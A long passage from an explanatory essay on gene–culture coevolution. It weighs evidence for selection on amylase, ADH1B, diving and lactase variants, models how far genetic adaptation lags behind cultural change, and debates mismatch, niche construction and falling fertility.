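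The Japanese evidence fits the farming account less well. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* gives estimates of about nine *AMY1* copies for a Jomon forager and about ten for a person of the later Yayoi period, against about five for a European hunter-gatherer. High copy numbers therefore existed in Japan before rice farming spread there, perhaps because foragers ate starchy wild plants, though the Jomon average can't be inferred from one person. Eating wild plants is also a cultural practice, and the cause may be starchy diets in general, whether the starch was farmed or gathered.

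Evidence from other animals supports that reading. Mice, rats, pigs and dogs gained extra amylase genes independently of humans, and mammals that people domesticated or that eat human food tend to have more copies. It is unclear why people with more amylase in their saliva would raise more children, since the pancreas digests most starch.

### Diving and drinking

The Bajau of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have lived from the sea for about a thousand years, and many dive for fish and shellfish on a single breath. During a dive the spleen contracts and releases red blood cells, which carry extra oxygen. In 2018 Melissa Ilardo and colleagues used ultrasound to measure the spleens of Bajau villagers and of the Saluan, a neighbouring farming people. Bajau spleens were about 50 per cent larger, even in Bajau who did not dive, so training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A variant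 near *PDE10A*, a gene that affects thyroid hormone, was unusually common among the Bajau, and its carriers had larger spleens.

The Bajau result comes from a sample of fewer than a hundred people, and nobody has shown that Bajau with the variant raise more children. There is also no ancient DNA to show when the variant spread. In a thousand years, or about 36 generations, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage could rise in frequency from 10 to about 39 per cent. Diving could therefore have selected for the variant if it was already fairly common or if the ancestors of the Bajau were diving much earlier.

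The alcohol case has much better evidence of selection but a weaker link to a practice. The body first turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then breaks that down. A variant of the gene *ADH1B* speeds up the first step, so acetaldehyde can build up, and many carriers flush, feel ill and drink less. The variant is very common in East Asia. In 2010 Yi Peng and colleagues estimated that it arose there 10,000 to 7,000 years ago and linked its spread to rice farming. Kasser and colleagues cite rice as a possible cause of the spread because it led people to drink more alcohol.

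However, the variant also rose in western Eurasia, where people brewed from barley and grapes. Akbari and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 2.3 per cent there, with a probability of selection above 99 per cent. If drinking caused the selection, the drink need not have been rice wine. The cause may also have been something other than drinking, since heavy drinkers often die after having children, and the enzyme may have other effects that mattered more.

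| Practice and gene | Proposed benefit | Dating | Selection on the gene | The practice as its cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yam clearing; sickle-cell allele | Protection against malaria | No date for the effect of yams | Secure | Probable, as a contributor |
| Starchy diets; amylase copies | Better digestion of starch | First duplications 800,000 to 200,000 years ago; rise within the past 12,000 | Probable | Contested between farming and starch in general |
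| Bajau diving; *PDE10A* | Larger spleen and more oxygen | Unknown | Contested: one small study | Contested, though the mechanism fits |
| Rice farming; *ADH1B* | Less heavy drinking | 10,000 to 7,000 years ago in East Asia | Secure | Contested |

### Selection across the whole genome

Researchers who start from a cultural practice will find only the genes they already suspect. Akbari and colleagues instead tested 9.7 million variants for a steady rise or fall in frequency, regardless of what each variant did. They used DNA from 15,836 ancient West Eurasians who lived over a span of 18,000 years, including 10,016 with new data.

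The difficulty is that most changes in frequency have nothing to do with selection. Earlier scans allowed for migration by modelling each population as a mixture of older ones. Akbari and colleagues instead calculated how closely each person was related to every other person in the sample. For each variant they then fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + st + g

where *p* is the variant's frequency in the population to which a person belonged, *t* is the date, α is a constant for that variant and *g* is the part that a person's relatedness to everyone else can explain. If the date improves the prediction once *g* is in place, the variant has followed a trend that migration and chance don't account for.

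The raw test gave far too many positive results, so the researchers used the UK Biobank, a large health database of living people, as an independent way to set the threshold. The stronger a variant's signal of selection, the more likely it was to affect some measured trait, until the likelihood levelled off at about 5.2 times that of random variants. If many false signals had remained beyond that point, a stricter threshold should have removed some of them, and the likelihood should have kept rising. In simulations, the same pattern appeared only when the researchers included selection for or against particular variants.

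At that threshold, 479 separate places in the genome show selection, 69 of them in a cluster of immune genes on chromosome 6. The first such scan of ancient DNA from the region, in 2015, found 12, and one in 2024 found 21. At a looser threshold, where about half the signals should be false, 7,689 places outside the immune cluster show signals of selection, which implies more than 3,800 real ones. Of 38 places that five earlier scans, including the one by Le and colleagues, had reported, 20 failed the new test, mostly because the earlier methods had not fully allowed for the mixing of populations.

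Outside the immune cluster, the median selection coefficient is 0.86 per cent. This is measured over two generations, so the odds of a typical favoured variant grow by only about 0.43 per cent each generation. Such a variant would rise in frequency from 10 to about 33 per cent over 10,000 years. It would need about 31,000 years to rise from 1 to 50 per cent, roughly three times as long as farming has existed, so the speed of the lactase variant is not typical.

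Steady selection explains only about 2 per cent of the changes in allele frequency in this period. Migration, chance and fluctuating selection explain the rest. That figure is consistent with hundreds of variants having been selected, because millions of variants changed in frequency.

### Did selection accelerate?

The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* describes the acceleration as a finding, but the paper itself is more cautious. Akbari and colleagues point out that if selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, many variants should have reached 100 per cent in one population but not in others. Geneticists find only a handful of such differences. One explanation is that selection intensified when people's ways of living began to change quickly. The other is that selection was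 always common but often changed direction, so few variants reached 100 per cent.

There is direct evidence that selection on a gene variant can reverse. A variant of the immune gene *TYK2*, which makes people with two copies very susceptible to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. A variant that raises the risk of multiple sclerosis rose from almost nothing to about 16 per cent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, and then selection began to act against it. In both cases, a new mix of infections may have made a useful variant harmful. The main test assumes that selection is constant, so it can miss reversals in which the rise and fall partly cancel out. Such reversals are therefore probably more common than the published list suggests.

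The evidence that selection intensified is that variants affecting immunity, blood, metabolism and the heart show stronger selection in the Bronze Age than before it. But the earlier period combines hunter-gatherers with the first farmers, so the comparison can't show that selection sped up when farming began. The result fits better with a later cause, such as denser settlement or a build-up of diseases from livestock.

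Hawks and colleagues' mechanism also looks too narrow for these data. About a third of the favoured variants are the original human version of the DNA, and another third are mutations roughly ten times older than their recent rise in frequency would imply. At most, the remaining third could be new mutations that selection has favoured from the start. Population growth may have supplied some useful mutations, but selection mostly worked on variants that people already had.

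### From a selected variant to a cultural cause

A steady rise in a variant's frequency over 10,000 years shows that the variant, or a nearby one inherited with it, helped its carriers to leave descendants, but it doesn't show how. About 62 per cent of the variants with strong signals of selection affect some trait that researchers have measured in living people, but that trait may be a side effect. The Broad Institute gives the example of the sickle-cell variant, where a database that listed only the link to anaemia would miss the protection against malaria.

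Le and colleagues found that the frequencies of *FUT2* gene variants changed during the shift to farming. People with two copies of one variant resist norovirus, a stomach infection, and might have done better in crowded villages. The variants also affect levels of vitamin B12, which is plentiful in meat but virtually absent from wheat and barley. Farming could have caused the change through disease or diet, but an epidemic unrelated to farming could also have caused it.

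Genetic variants sometimes spread even when a cultural practice makes them harmful. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, in which wheat damages the gut, rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent in western Eurasia within the past 4,000 years, when people there had already been eating wheat for millennia. Akbari and colleagues suspect that the variant protected people against some infection.

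A variant of *CCR5* that now protects against HIV rose in frequency from about 2 to 8 per cent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. These dates rule out the Black Death, to which researchers once attributed the variant's spread, because it came much later. However, the plague bacterium was already circulating for much of that period.

To tie a variant to a practice, researchers need to know that the practice came first and that the variant helps people who follow it. Ideally, they can also compare those people with similar people who don't follow it. Dairying meets these conditions unusually well, partly because different variants arose in different herding peoples. Researchers have not yet met any of these conditions for most of the 479 places.

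### Scores that combine many variants

Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on traits such as height or body fat. Geneticists add them up in a polygenic score, which weights each variant by its apparent effect in living people. Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for the ancient people and found several that changed by about half to one standard deviation of modern variation over 10,000 years. For example, the scores for body fat and schizophrenia fell, and those for intelligence tests, household income and years of schooling rose.

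These results need more caution than those for single variants, because a small bias repeated across thousands of variants can add up to a large false trend. For example, the height score appeared to change over time with a *P* value of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸, but the change was no longer significant after a correction for ancestry.

To check for bias from European ancestry, the researchers recalculated the schooling score with effects measured in East Asia, where any such bias should be absent, and the trend remained. It also appeared, much more weakly, when they used comparisons within families. Some selection on these variants therefore seems real, but it is unclear what it favoured. Nobody went to school for most of the period, and many of the variants that raise the schooling score also lower the risk of traits linked to diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The rise mostly stopped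 about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland over the past century selection has pushed the schooling score down. The Broad Institute warns against concluding that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier.

### How many cases are secure?

Le and colleagues observe that researchers have discussed gene–culture coevolution widely but documented few examples, and they attribute this to a lack of ancient DNA. Far more ancient DNA is now available, but researchers have identified selected variants much faster than they have connected them to cultural practices.

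Kasser and colleagues think the shortage of cases comes partly from how researchers define gene–culture coevolution. Most count only cases in which culture changes natural selection, but culture also affects who moves where, who marries whom and how large a population becomes. Kasser and colleagues would count any causal influence between culture and genes, even in one direction.

The kula is a ring of gift exchange among islands off eastern New Guinea, in which men sailed from island to island with shell necklaces and armbands. Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, are more alike across the kula islands than DNA that passes only through mothers, as one would expect if the travelling men fathered children along the way. A later study of 192 people found that the kula islands shared more inherited stretches of DNA with each other than islands outside the ring did. But this sharing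 goes back thousands of years, to before the earliest archaeological evidence of the kula, so family ties may have helped to create the exchange.

If parents pass on both a language and their genes, the two will show similar patterns on a map without either having affected the other. Kasser and colleagues would not count that as gene–culture coevolution.

The wider definition is useful for explaining human genetic variation as a whole, most of which owes little to selection, but it is less useful for judging whether genes keep up with culture. The kula exchange of necklaces changed which islands share genes, but it didn't make people genetically better suited to the exchange. Only selection can adapt people to a practice, and the critics are right that few cases of such selection are well established.

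## How far genetic selection falls behind cultural change

Well-established cases of gene–culture coevolution may be scarce partly because few cultural practices last long enough for selection to adapt people to them. Several separate delays slow genetic adaptation, and a practice has to outlast all those that apply to it.

### Why genes respond slowly

Genetic selection goes through one round per generation. At 28 years per generation, there have been about 360 rounds in the 10,000 years since farming began. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many generations in 15 days.

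Sometimes the useful variant doesn't exist yet. At a mutation rate of one in 80 million per DNA letter, a population of 10,000 people produces a particular change only about once in 4,000 generations. Most new variants vanish by chance, because their single carrier has no children or doesn't pass them on. With an advantage of 5 per cent, only about one in ten survives this stage, so the average wait for a lasting mutation is some 40,000 generations, or more than a million years. In a population of ten million, the wait is about 40 generations. It is shorter if changes at several sites have the same effect, as with lactase persistence, and there is no wait if people already carry the variant, as with extra amylase copies.

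Most advantages are also small. If a new diet kills 2 per cent of children and a variant prevents all those deaths, its carriers have an advantage of only about 2 per cent. If half of all families keep to the old diet, the average advantage drops to about 1 per cent and the variant takes roughly twice as long to spread.

Selection can only use differences that children inherit. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, set out the standard rule, known as the breeder's equation:

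R = h²S

Here *S* is the difference between a trait's average among the people who survive to become parents and its average among everyone before selection. *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average, and *h*² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes with additive effects. Suppose a famine kills mostly thin people, so that the survivors' normal weight averages 2 kilograms more than that of the whole population before the famine. With a heritability of 0.5, their children will average 1 kilogram more than that population. If the differences in weight came entirely from diet, the children would be no heavier than that population.

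Genes that affect several traits slow the response further, because a variant that improves one trait may worsen another. Bürger and Krall note that breeders have shifted traits by several standard deviations, but partly by spreading harmful recessive alleles. When the breeders stopped selecting, the trait's average often moved partway back toward its original value.

Finally, a cultural practice may change before selection has had much effect. A variant that starts at a frequency of 0.1 per cent with an advantage of 5 per cent reaches only about 0.16 per cent after ten generations, or 280 years. If people give up the practice at that point, strong selection will have left the population almost unchanged.

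### Measuring the two speeds

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene-culture coevolution in the age of genomics*, consider it normal for culture to evolve faster than genes. For a long time, though, the evidence was mostly examples, and not all of them supported this view. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next.

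*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) systematically compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 in the bodies of wild animals, living and fossil. Each cultural rate was for one dimension of one kind of object, such as arrowhead length, pot thickness or house pit depth. Most of the objects came from North America. Perreault excluded animals in laboratories and in places that people had disturbed.

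He measured both kinds of change in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) in a million years:

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. An arrowhead that grows from 30 to 33 millimetres in 200 years has changed at about 480 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, arrowheads, longhouses and finch beaks all fit on one scale.

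The artefacts changed at 4,709 darwins on average and the animals at 3,187, a ratio of about 1.5. But these averages mix changes measured over months with changes measured over millennia, and the measured rate depends heavily on the interval. If arrowheads grow for a century and shrink back in the next, a comparison across both centuries shows no change. A trait may also stop changing once it works well, so its average rate falls as the interval gets longer. Biologists had long known about this effect in animals, and Perreault found it in artefacts too. It partly explains why recent culture seems to change faster than ancient culture, since archaeologists can usually date recent objects at shorter intervals.

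After allowing for the interval, he estimated typical rates over one year of 21,989 darwins for artefacts and 14,707 for animals, again a ratio of about 1.5. Over 1,000 years the typical rates were 349 and 61, so artefacts changed 5.7 times as fast. In that time, a typical artefact dimension changed by about 42 per cent and a typical animal dimension by about 6 per cent.

Even that understates culture's advantage for humans, because many of the animals had much shorter generations than ours. Perreault therefore recalculated the rates as change per generation, using 20 years for people, and left out the fossils because nobody knows their generation times well. Culture still changed faster over every interval, including intervals shorter than a human generation. His printed coefficients imply that it changed roughly 35 to 40 times faster, but the standard errors beside them don't match the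 stated significance levels, so that figure is only rough. The AI researcher Quintin Pope's estimate that culture is about 100,000 times faster than genes is not based on measurements like these.

In 2020 the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. They compared changes in American pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, articles in the *British Medical Journal* and the body sizes of cars with changes in a dozen animals, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths. Most of the animals changed about as fast as the cultural objects. But biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see evolution happen within decades, as Scientific American notes, so their rates are probably the upper limit for organisms. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objected that the animals have generations of about a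 year, so culture that matches their speed changes far faster than the biology of a species that lives as long as ours. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects changed faster than human biology. He had no suitable data on computers but expected that they had changed very fast.

Perreault's figures have other weaknesses, though most of them make culture look too slow. When pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters adopted a new style or other people moved in, so the fastest changes tend to be missing from the record. Some of the fast short-term change in animals may be growth in response to food or weather rather than genetic change. It is also unclear how well the sizes of objects represent norms and institutions.

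Knowing how much faster culture changes than genes isn't enough to work out how far genes fall behind, because they fall behind only when a cultural change alters which physical traits or inclinations lead to the most descendants. The thickness of window glass in the Pacific Northwest, for example, changed quickly during the nineteenth century, but people didn't need different genes to live with the new glass.

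### A trait that follows a moving target

The genetic lag is the difference between the trait value that selection favours and the population's average value. In the early 1990s, the geneticists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed how large this lag becomes when the favoured value keeps changing. Their model covers traits such as height, which depend on many genes with small effects. People already differ in these genes, so selection can begin without waiting for a new mutation.

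Suppose that a trait follows a bell curve with variance *V*, and that a person's chance of surviving to have children falls with distance *d* from the best value by a factor of

exp(−d² / 2ω²)

The larger the width ω, the weaker the selection. If ω² is 20 times the trait variance, a person's chance of survival is about 2.5 per cent lower at one standard deviation from the best trait value than at that value, and about 10 per cent lower at two standard deviations.

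Selection moves the average of the survivors towards the best value by a fraction *V* / (ω² + *V*) of the gap, which is 1/21 here. Children inherit only the genetic part of that shift, so the fraction of the gap that closes each generation is

c = h²V / (ω² + V)

With a heritability of 0.5, selection closes 0.5/21, or 2.4 per cent, of the gap between the trait's average and its best value each generation. If a sudden change opened a gap and the best value then stayed fixed, half the gap would remain after 29 generations, or about 800 years.

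Now let the best value move by *v* standard deviations every generation. At first the population hardly responds, because the gap is small and selection is weak. As the gap widens, selection strengthens, until the population moves exactly as fast as its target. At that point the gap grows by *v* and shrinks by *c* times the lag in each generation, so

lag = v / c

If the best value of a trait moves by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, the population average settles into a steady lag of 0.42 standard deviations behind it. If the trait were height, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, the best height would rise by 0.7 millimetres per generation and people would be on average about 3 centimetres too short.

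The delay in time is 1/*c*, whatever the target's speed. People in this example always have the average height that was best 42 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, earlier. A faster target leaves them further behind only because it covers more ground in those 1,200 years. Lower heritability or more tolerant selection lengthens the delay itself:

| Heritability | ω² in trait variances | Gap closed per generation | Delay | Lag at 0.01 per generation | Lag at 0.1 per generation |
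|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.4% | 42 generations | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.95% | 105 generations | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% | 202 generations | 2.02 | 20.2 |

The large lags in the last column are not believable as predictions. At a lag of 4.2 standard deviations, only about one person in 75,000 would reach the favoured height, and a third fewer children would survive than if there were no lag. The formula only works if the survival curve keeps its shape that far from the favoured height and the trait keeps the same bell curve after generations of severe selection. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, point out that the trait's curve becomes lopsided, with a tail of poorly suited individuals, and that this slows the response to selection.

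A speed of 0.1 standard deviations per generation is also close to the limit beyond which a population dies out. For a population that could otherwise double each generation, Bürger and Krall's formula gives a limit of about 0.13 with the values in the top row. Kopp and Matuszewski give 0.1 as a rule of thumb for the fastest change a species can sustain, with higher limits where populations are large, heritability is high or selection is strong. Faster change is possible for a short time. During one drought, the average beak size of Darwin's finches shifted by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85 per cent of the birds died.

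Genetic change in people seems to have been far slower than this limit. Akbari and colleagues found polygenic scores that changed by half to one standard deviation over 10,000 years, which is only about 0.001 to 0.003 standard deviations per generation. These rates don't show how fast the targets moved, because a slow response could mean that the target moved slowly, that selection was weak, or that the target kept changing direction.

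### Lasting and reversing change

Suppose a new practice shifts the best value of a trait by one standard deviation, and selection closes 2.4 per cent of the remaining gap each generation. If the practice lasts five generations, the population moves by 0.11 standard deviations, and selection starts to undo even that when the practice ends. If the practice lasts 250 generations, or 7,000 years, the gap closes almost completely.

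How fast a practice spreads matters much less than how long it lasts. Farming may take over a region within one lifetime and open a wide gap between culture and genes, but selection has time to close that gap if later generations keep farming for thousands of years. A ban on alcohol that one ruler imposes and the next lifts would not create steady selection pressure.

If the best value in the model swings back and forth every ten generations, the population's average moves only about 4 per cent as far as the best value does. The figure is 36 per cent for a swing of 100 generations and 97 per cent for one of 1,000. With the 100-generation swing, the response is also late, and the average reaches its furthest point about 20 generations after the best value has turned back.

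Bürger and Krall find that when the target moves away and back every few generations, a population does better to stay where it is, and more genetic variation brings no benefit. Random changes that are unrelated from one generation to the next are no easier to follow, because parents who did well under one set of conditions pass on genes that may be wrong for the next. Kopp and Matuszewski note that populations can follow random changes better if conditions tend to persist.

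Much cultural change probably reverses over time. If an artefact kept growing at Perreault's typical one-year rate for 1,000 years, it would end up more than three billion times its original size, whereas the typical change over 1,000 years was 42 per cent. Year-to-year rates therefore overstate the challenge for genetic selection, which can respond only to the slower trend that remains after the reversals. But people born during a swing have to live with it even if the practice later changes back, so a slow trend can hide real hardship.

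### What the model omits

A moving target can increase genetic variation by making previously rare alleles more common. Kopp and Matuszewski report that this can raise the genetic variance up to fourfold in populations with more than about 5,000 effective breeders, but has little effect below 200 or 300. If the genetic variance in the worked example quadrupled, about 9 per cent of the gap would close per generation, and the lag at a speed of 0.1 would fall from 4.2 to 1.1 times the original standard deviation. The increase takes time, however, and may come too late. Earlier models produced it only when the target moved in particular ways, such as in a steady trend or a regular cycle. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* examines a target that wanders at random, which is probably closer to how most environments change.

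The model also treats each trait separately. When two traits share genes, selection on one can move the other away from its best value, and the population may remain poorly adapted in a trait whose best value never changed. The model does not suit a gene of large effect, such as the lactase variant, whose spread follows the simpler formula for a single gene.

People can also adjust without any genetic change, by growing differently or by learning. For example, herders who can't digest fresh milk can avoid much of the problem by learning to make cheese. If such adjustments covered 80 per cent of each shift in conditions, the target for genetic selection would move only a fifth as fast, and the lag would be a fifth as large.

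The most important omission for humans is that culture responds to genes. In the model the target moves at a fixed speed regardless of how well people cope with it. In reality people may abandon a food that makes them ill, or change how they prepare it. Suppose that they shift their practices back towards what suits them by a fraction *d* of the gap in each generation. The steady lag then becomes

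lag = v / (c + d)

When *v* is 0.1 and *d* is 10 per cent, the lag is 0.8 standard deviations instead of 4.2, and most of the correction is cultural.

Culture can also respond to genetic change by moving further ahead. If people who digest milk well keep more cows and drink more milk, each genetic advance increases the milk drinking that genes have to adapt to. Genes may then never catch up, even though both are changing in the same direction. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) describes long-term coevolution as poorly understood. Calculating the lag for a real practice requires knowing how strongly genes and culture respond to each other, as well as how fast the culture changes.

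## Whether the genetic lag leaves people badly adapted

A population can lag behind the trait value that selection favours with little harm. In the moving-target model, a steady lag of 0.42 standard deviations reduces the number of surviving children by about 0.4 per cent, while a lag ten times as large reduces it by a third. Researchers disagree about how much people suffer from mismatch, which is harm to survival or reproduction that arises because a trait evolved under conditions that no longer hold.

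### Minds fitted to the past

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, hold that natural selection fitted the human mind to a way of life that has mostly disappeared. Our ancestors hunted and gathered in small groups for about two million years, or some 70,000 generations, and about 360 generations have passed since farming began. Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 1987 that psychological mechanisms should suit those ancestral conditions, "not necessarily to the twentieth-century industrialized world". Laland and Brown (2006) quote this passage to dispute it in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*.

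Lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood, spread within a few thousand years, but it needed only one changed letter of DNA. Evolutionary psychologists argue that a psychological mechanism can't respond quickly to selection because it depends on many genes that work together. On this view, a few hundred generations may be far too few to rebuild such a mechanism.

People still follow evolved tendencies, whether or not doing so still leads to more descendants. Sugar, fat and salt were probably scarce and valuable to hunter-gatherers, so a strong taste for them did little harm. Where supermarkets make them easy to get, the same taste leads people to eat enough of them to become ill.

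### Surroundings that people build for themselves

The biologist Kevin Laland and the psychologist Gillian Brown accept the example of sugar but treat it as an exception. Every species lags somewhat because selection takes time, but Laland and Brown deny that humans lag unusually far and suspect that we lag less than other primates. Their argument rests on niche construction, the process by which organisms change their own surroundings and so alter how selection acts on them.

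Much of what people make keeps conditions close to those their bodies already suit. Clothes and fires keep people warm in a cold climate, so there is little selection for bodies that resist cold. Laland and Brown compare this with earthworms, whose ancestors lived in water. Earthworms still have bodies suited to water because their tunnelling changes the soil so that they can draw plenty of water from it.

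When a practice creates a new problem, people can often solve it with another practice. Crowded towns suffered from measles, smallpox and typhoid, and people eventually responded with drains, clean water and vaccines. Laland and Brown admit that townspeople were badly adapted in the meantime. But that was a long time, since people had lived in towns for more than 5,000 years, or about 180 generations, before anyone vaccinated against smallpox.

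Where culture provides no remedy, Laland and Brown expect genes to respond, perhaps within a few hundred years. They cite a survey of selection in wild species, in which the median strength of selection would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or 0.04 standard deviations per generation. The polygenic scores that Akbari and colleagues tracked in people changed less than a tenth as fast. If people are well adapted to modern life, most of that adaptation must be cultural.

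Laland and Brown also doubt that minds are especially hard for selection to change. The genes behind most of the proposed mechanisms are unknown, and some traits that respond quickly to selection in the wild are complex and depend on many genes. This is a fair objection to treating the mind as fixed since the Stone Age, but it isn't evidence that the mind has changed.

Their main evidence that people are well adapted is the growth of the human population. It grew fastest after people took up farming, technology and medicine, the parts of modern life least like ancestral life. If modern behaviour were mostly harmful to reproduction, they argue, the population should shrink. The growth shows that the new ways of living helped people, on balance, to raise more children, but not that every inherited trait still helps. A population can grow quickly even if a taste for sugar holds it back a little.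 The argument also depends on the growth continuing.

### Milk without the gene

Dairying is a good test of the claim that culture closes most gaps before genes need to. Cheesemaking removes most of the lactose from milk, and fermentation removes some. Suppose that people who can't digest lactose have a disadvantage *s*, and that such methods prevent a fraction *e* of the harm. The remaining disadvantage is

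s(1 − e)

A remedy that prevents 80 per cent of the harm therefore makes the lactase variant spread about five times as slowly.

Herders of the Afanasievo culture brought dairying to Mongolia about 5,000 years ago, according to *Microbial dynamics and Pseudomonas natural product production in milk and dairy products*, and it is still the main livelihood of nearly a third of the population. Mongolians milk more species than people in any other country, yet few of them are lactase persistent.

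Mare's milk makes this more surprising. *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?* gives its lactose content as 6.6 grams per 100 grams, compared with 4.7 for cow's milk, so the variant should have been especially useful to Central Asian herders. But they drink mare's milk fermented, as kumis or, in Mongolia, *ajrag*. They never drink milk raw, and when they use it unfermented, they heat it and add only small amounts to other things.

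Five thousand years is about 180 generations. The variant seems to have had an advantage of about 5 per cent in northern Europe, which could have raised it from 0.1 to about 60 per cent of gene copies in that time. If fermentation removed four fifths of the advantage, the variant would have reached only about 0.6 per cent.

The variant's low frequency in Mongolia fits Laland and Brown's view, but it would also be low if very few early herders had carried the variant, since selection would have had little to act on. Evidence from Armenia makes that explanation less likely in general. People there have used milk since at least the fourth millennium BC, and part of the DNA in which Irving-Pease and colleagues found selection for the European variant came from hunter-gatherers of the Caucasus. Yet *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia* reports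 that persistence variants never became common there in prehistory, and suggests fermentation as a possible reason.

Northern Europe is harder for Laland and Brown to explain, because selection strongly favoured the variant there even though farmers had cheese and yogurt too. Under the scarcity hypothesis, these foods were an adequate remedy except in a famine. Much of the selection would have remained, because more people died in famines than in other years.

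### The genetic cost of a remedy

Remedies also protect harmful variants that selection would otherwise remove. Suppose that a rare variant costs its carriers a fraction *s* of their children, and that new mutations create copies of it at rate *u*. Its frequency *q* settles where the losses equal the new supply:

sq = u, or q = u / s

If medicine reduces the variant's harm from the loss of half of a carrier's expected children to the loss of a twentieth, the variant eventually becomes ten times as common. Half of this rise takes about 14 generations, or nearly 400 years. By the end, many more people need treatment. Ten times as many people each bear a tenth of the original harm, so the total loss of children returns to its original level, and only a better remedy would reduce it again.

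Laland and Brown use short sight as an example. Genes for it caused little trouble until children began reading and doing other close work, and glasses then removed most of the disadvantage. Laland and Brown object to calling such genes less adaptive, because selection acts on the whole person, including the glasses.

The Caesarean section is a more serious case. Before surgeons could perform it safely, some difficult births killed the mother, the baby or both. Now both usually survive, and a daughter may inherit whatever made her own birth difficult. Waring and Wood report that a girl born by Caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. A remedy can therefore keep people well adapted while making them more dependent on it.

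### Culture in place of genes

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, think that humans are inheriting less of what they need to survive through genes and more of it through culture. They call the process cultural pre-emption, because a cultural practice solves a problem before selection on genes can. Kasser and colleagues describe this as cultural inheritance "crowding out" genetic inheritance. If Waring and Wood are right, the genetic lag matters less and less, because people no longer depend mainly on genes to adapt.

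*Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the preprint of Waring and Wood's 2025 paper in BioScience, divides the transition into three stages. In the first, people evolved genes that made them better at learning from each other. Genes constrained culture only at this stage. In the second, genes and culture built on each other, as with dairying and lactase persistence. In the third, people mostly solve problems culturally before genes can respond, for example with lactase pills, gluten-free food and the removal of wisdom teeth. Waring and Wood estimate that humans entered this third stage recently and are still far from the end of the transition.

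Most of these remedies require an organised society. Whether a mother survives a difficult birth depends on the hospitals around her as well as her own body. Waring and Wood therefore expect a person's chances to depend increasingly on the group and less on individual differences.

They propose to measure the shift from genes to culture with the ratio

T = C / (C + G)

where *C* is the share of the differences between people in some trait that culture explains, and *G* is the share that genes explain. As culture takes over, *T* should approach 1. The trouble is that the most important practices are often those that everyone shares. If every child went to equally good schools, schooling would explain none of the differences in what children know, and genes would explain more of those that remained. *T* could therefore fall just as culture became more important. Waring and Wood themselves say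 that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in human traits.

### Why people have fewer children

Drains and vaccines, which help people survive and raise children, fit all three views. The views differ on whether cultural remedies generally serve reproduction or other ends, such as comfort, health and freedom. Birth control is the hard case because it solves a problem for the people who use it but leaves them with fewer descendants.

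For much of history, women could have five to seven children, and many of those children died young. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* describes how fertility fell within one or two generations to below replacement, the level of about 2.1 children per woman at which a population sustains itself. Genetic change can't explain such a fast fall. In two generations, even a variant with a 10 per cent advantage would rise in frequency only from 10 to about 12 per cent. The paper attributes the fall mostly to social and economic changes, including contraception, city life, and women's education and paid work.

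Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite evidence against the idea that small families are an adaptation. According to that idea, parents with few children can feed and educate each of them better, and might end up with more descendants if those children then had larger families themselves. But Hillard Kaplan and colleagues found in 1995 that the number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with the number of children. A later study found that the same genetic influences affected both numbers, as one would expect if people with more children simply had more grandchildren.

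Laland and Brown called it "an unproven assumption" that contraception had separated adaptive behaviour from reproductive success, though they allowed some notable exceptions. They also counted stable or slightly shrinking populations in rich countries as a sign of largely adaptive behaviour. That view is hard to maintain if fertility stays well below replacement, because at 1.5 children per woman each generation is only about 71 per cent as large as the one before.

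The mismatch view offers a simple explanation for low fertility. Before people had reliable birth control, a desire for sex and an attachment to the children they already had were enough to produce descendants, so selection didn't have to produce a strong wish for a particular number of children. Contraception separated sex from births, much as cheap sugar separated sweetness from good nutrition. This explains why low fertility is possible, but cultural and economic history is needed to explain when births fell and why some countries have more children than others.

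Waring and Wood think culture can lead people to have fewer children, and so pass on fewer genes, as long as this helps people learn and pass on useful practices. They predict that selection against childless people will weaken in the long run, because skilled members will become more valuable to groups than additional members. It is hard to see how the value of their skills could weaken this selection, because childless people pass on no genes directly, however much they contribute to their group. If people partly inherit the tendency to have few or no children, that tendency should become rarer.

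### Whether genes are responding

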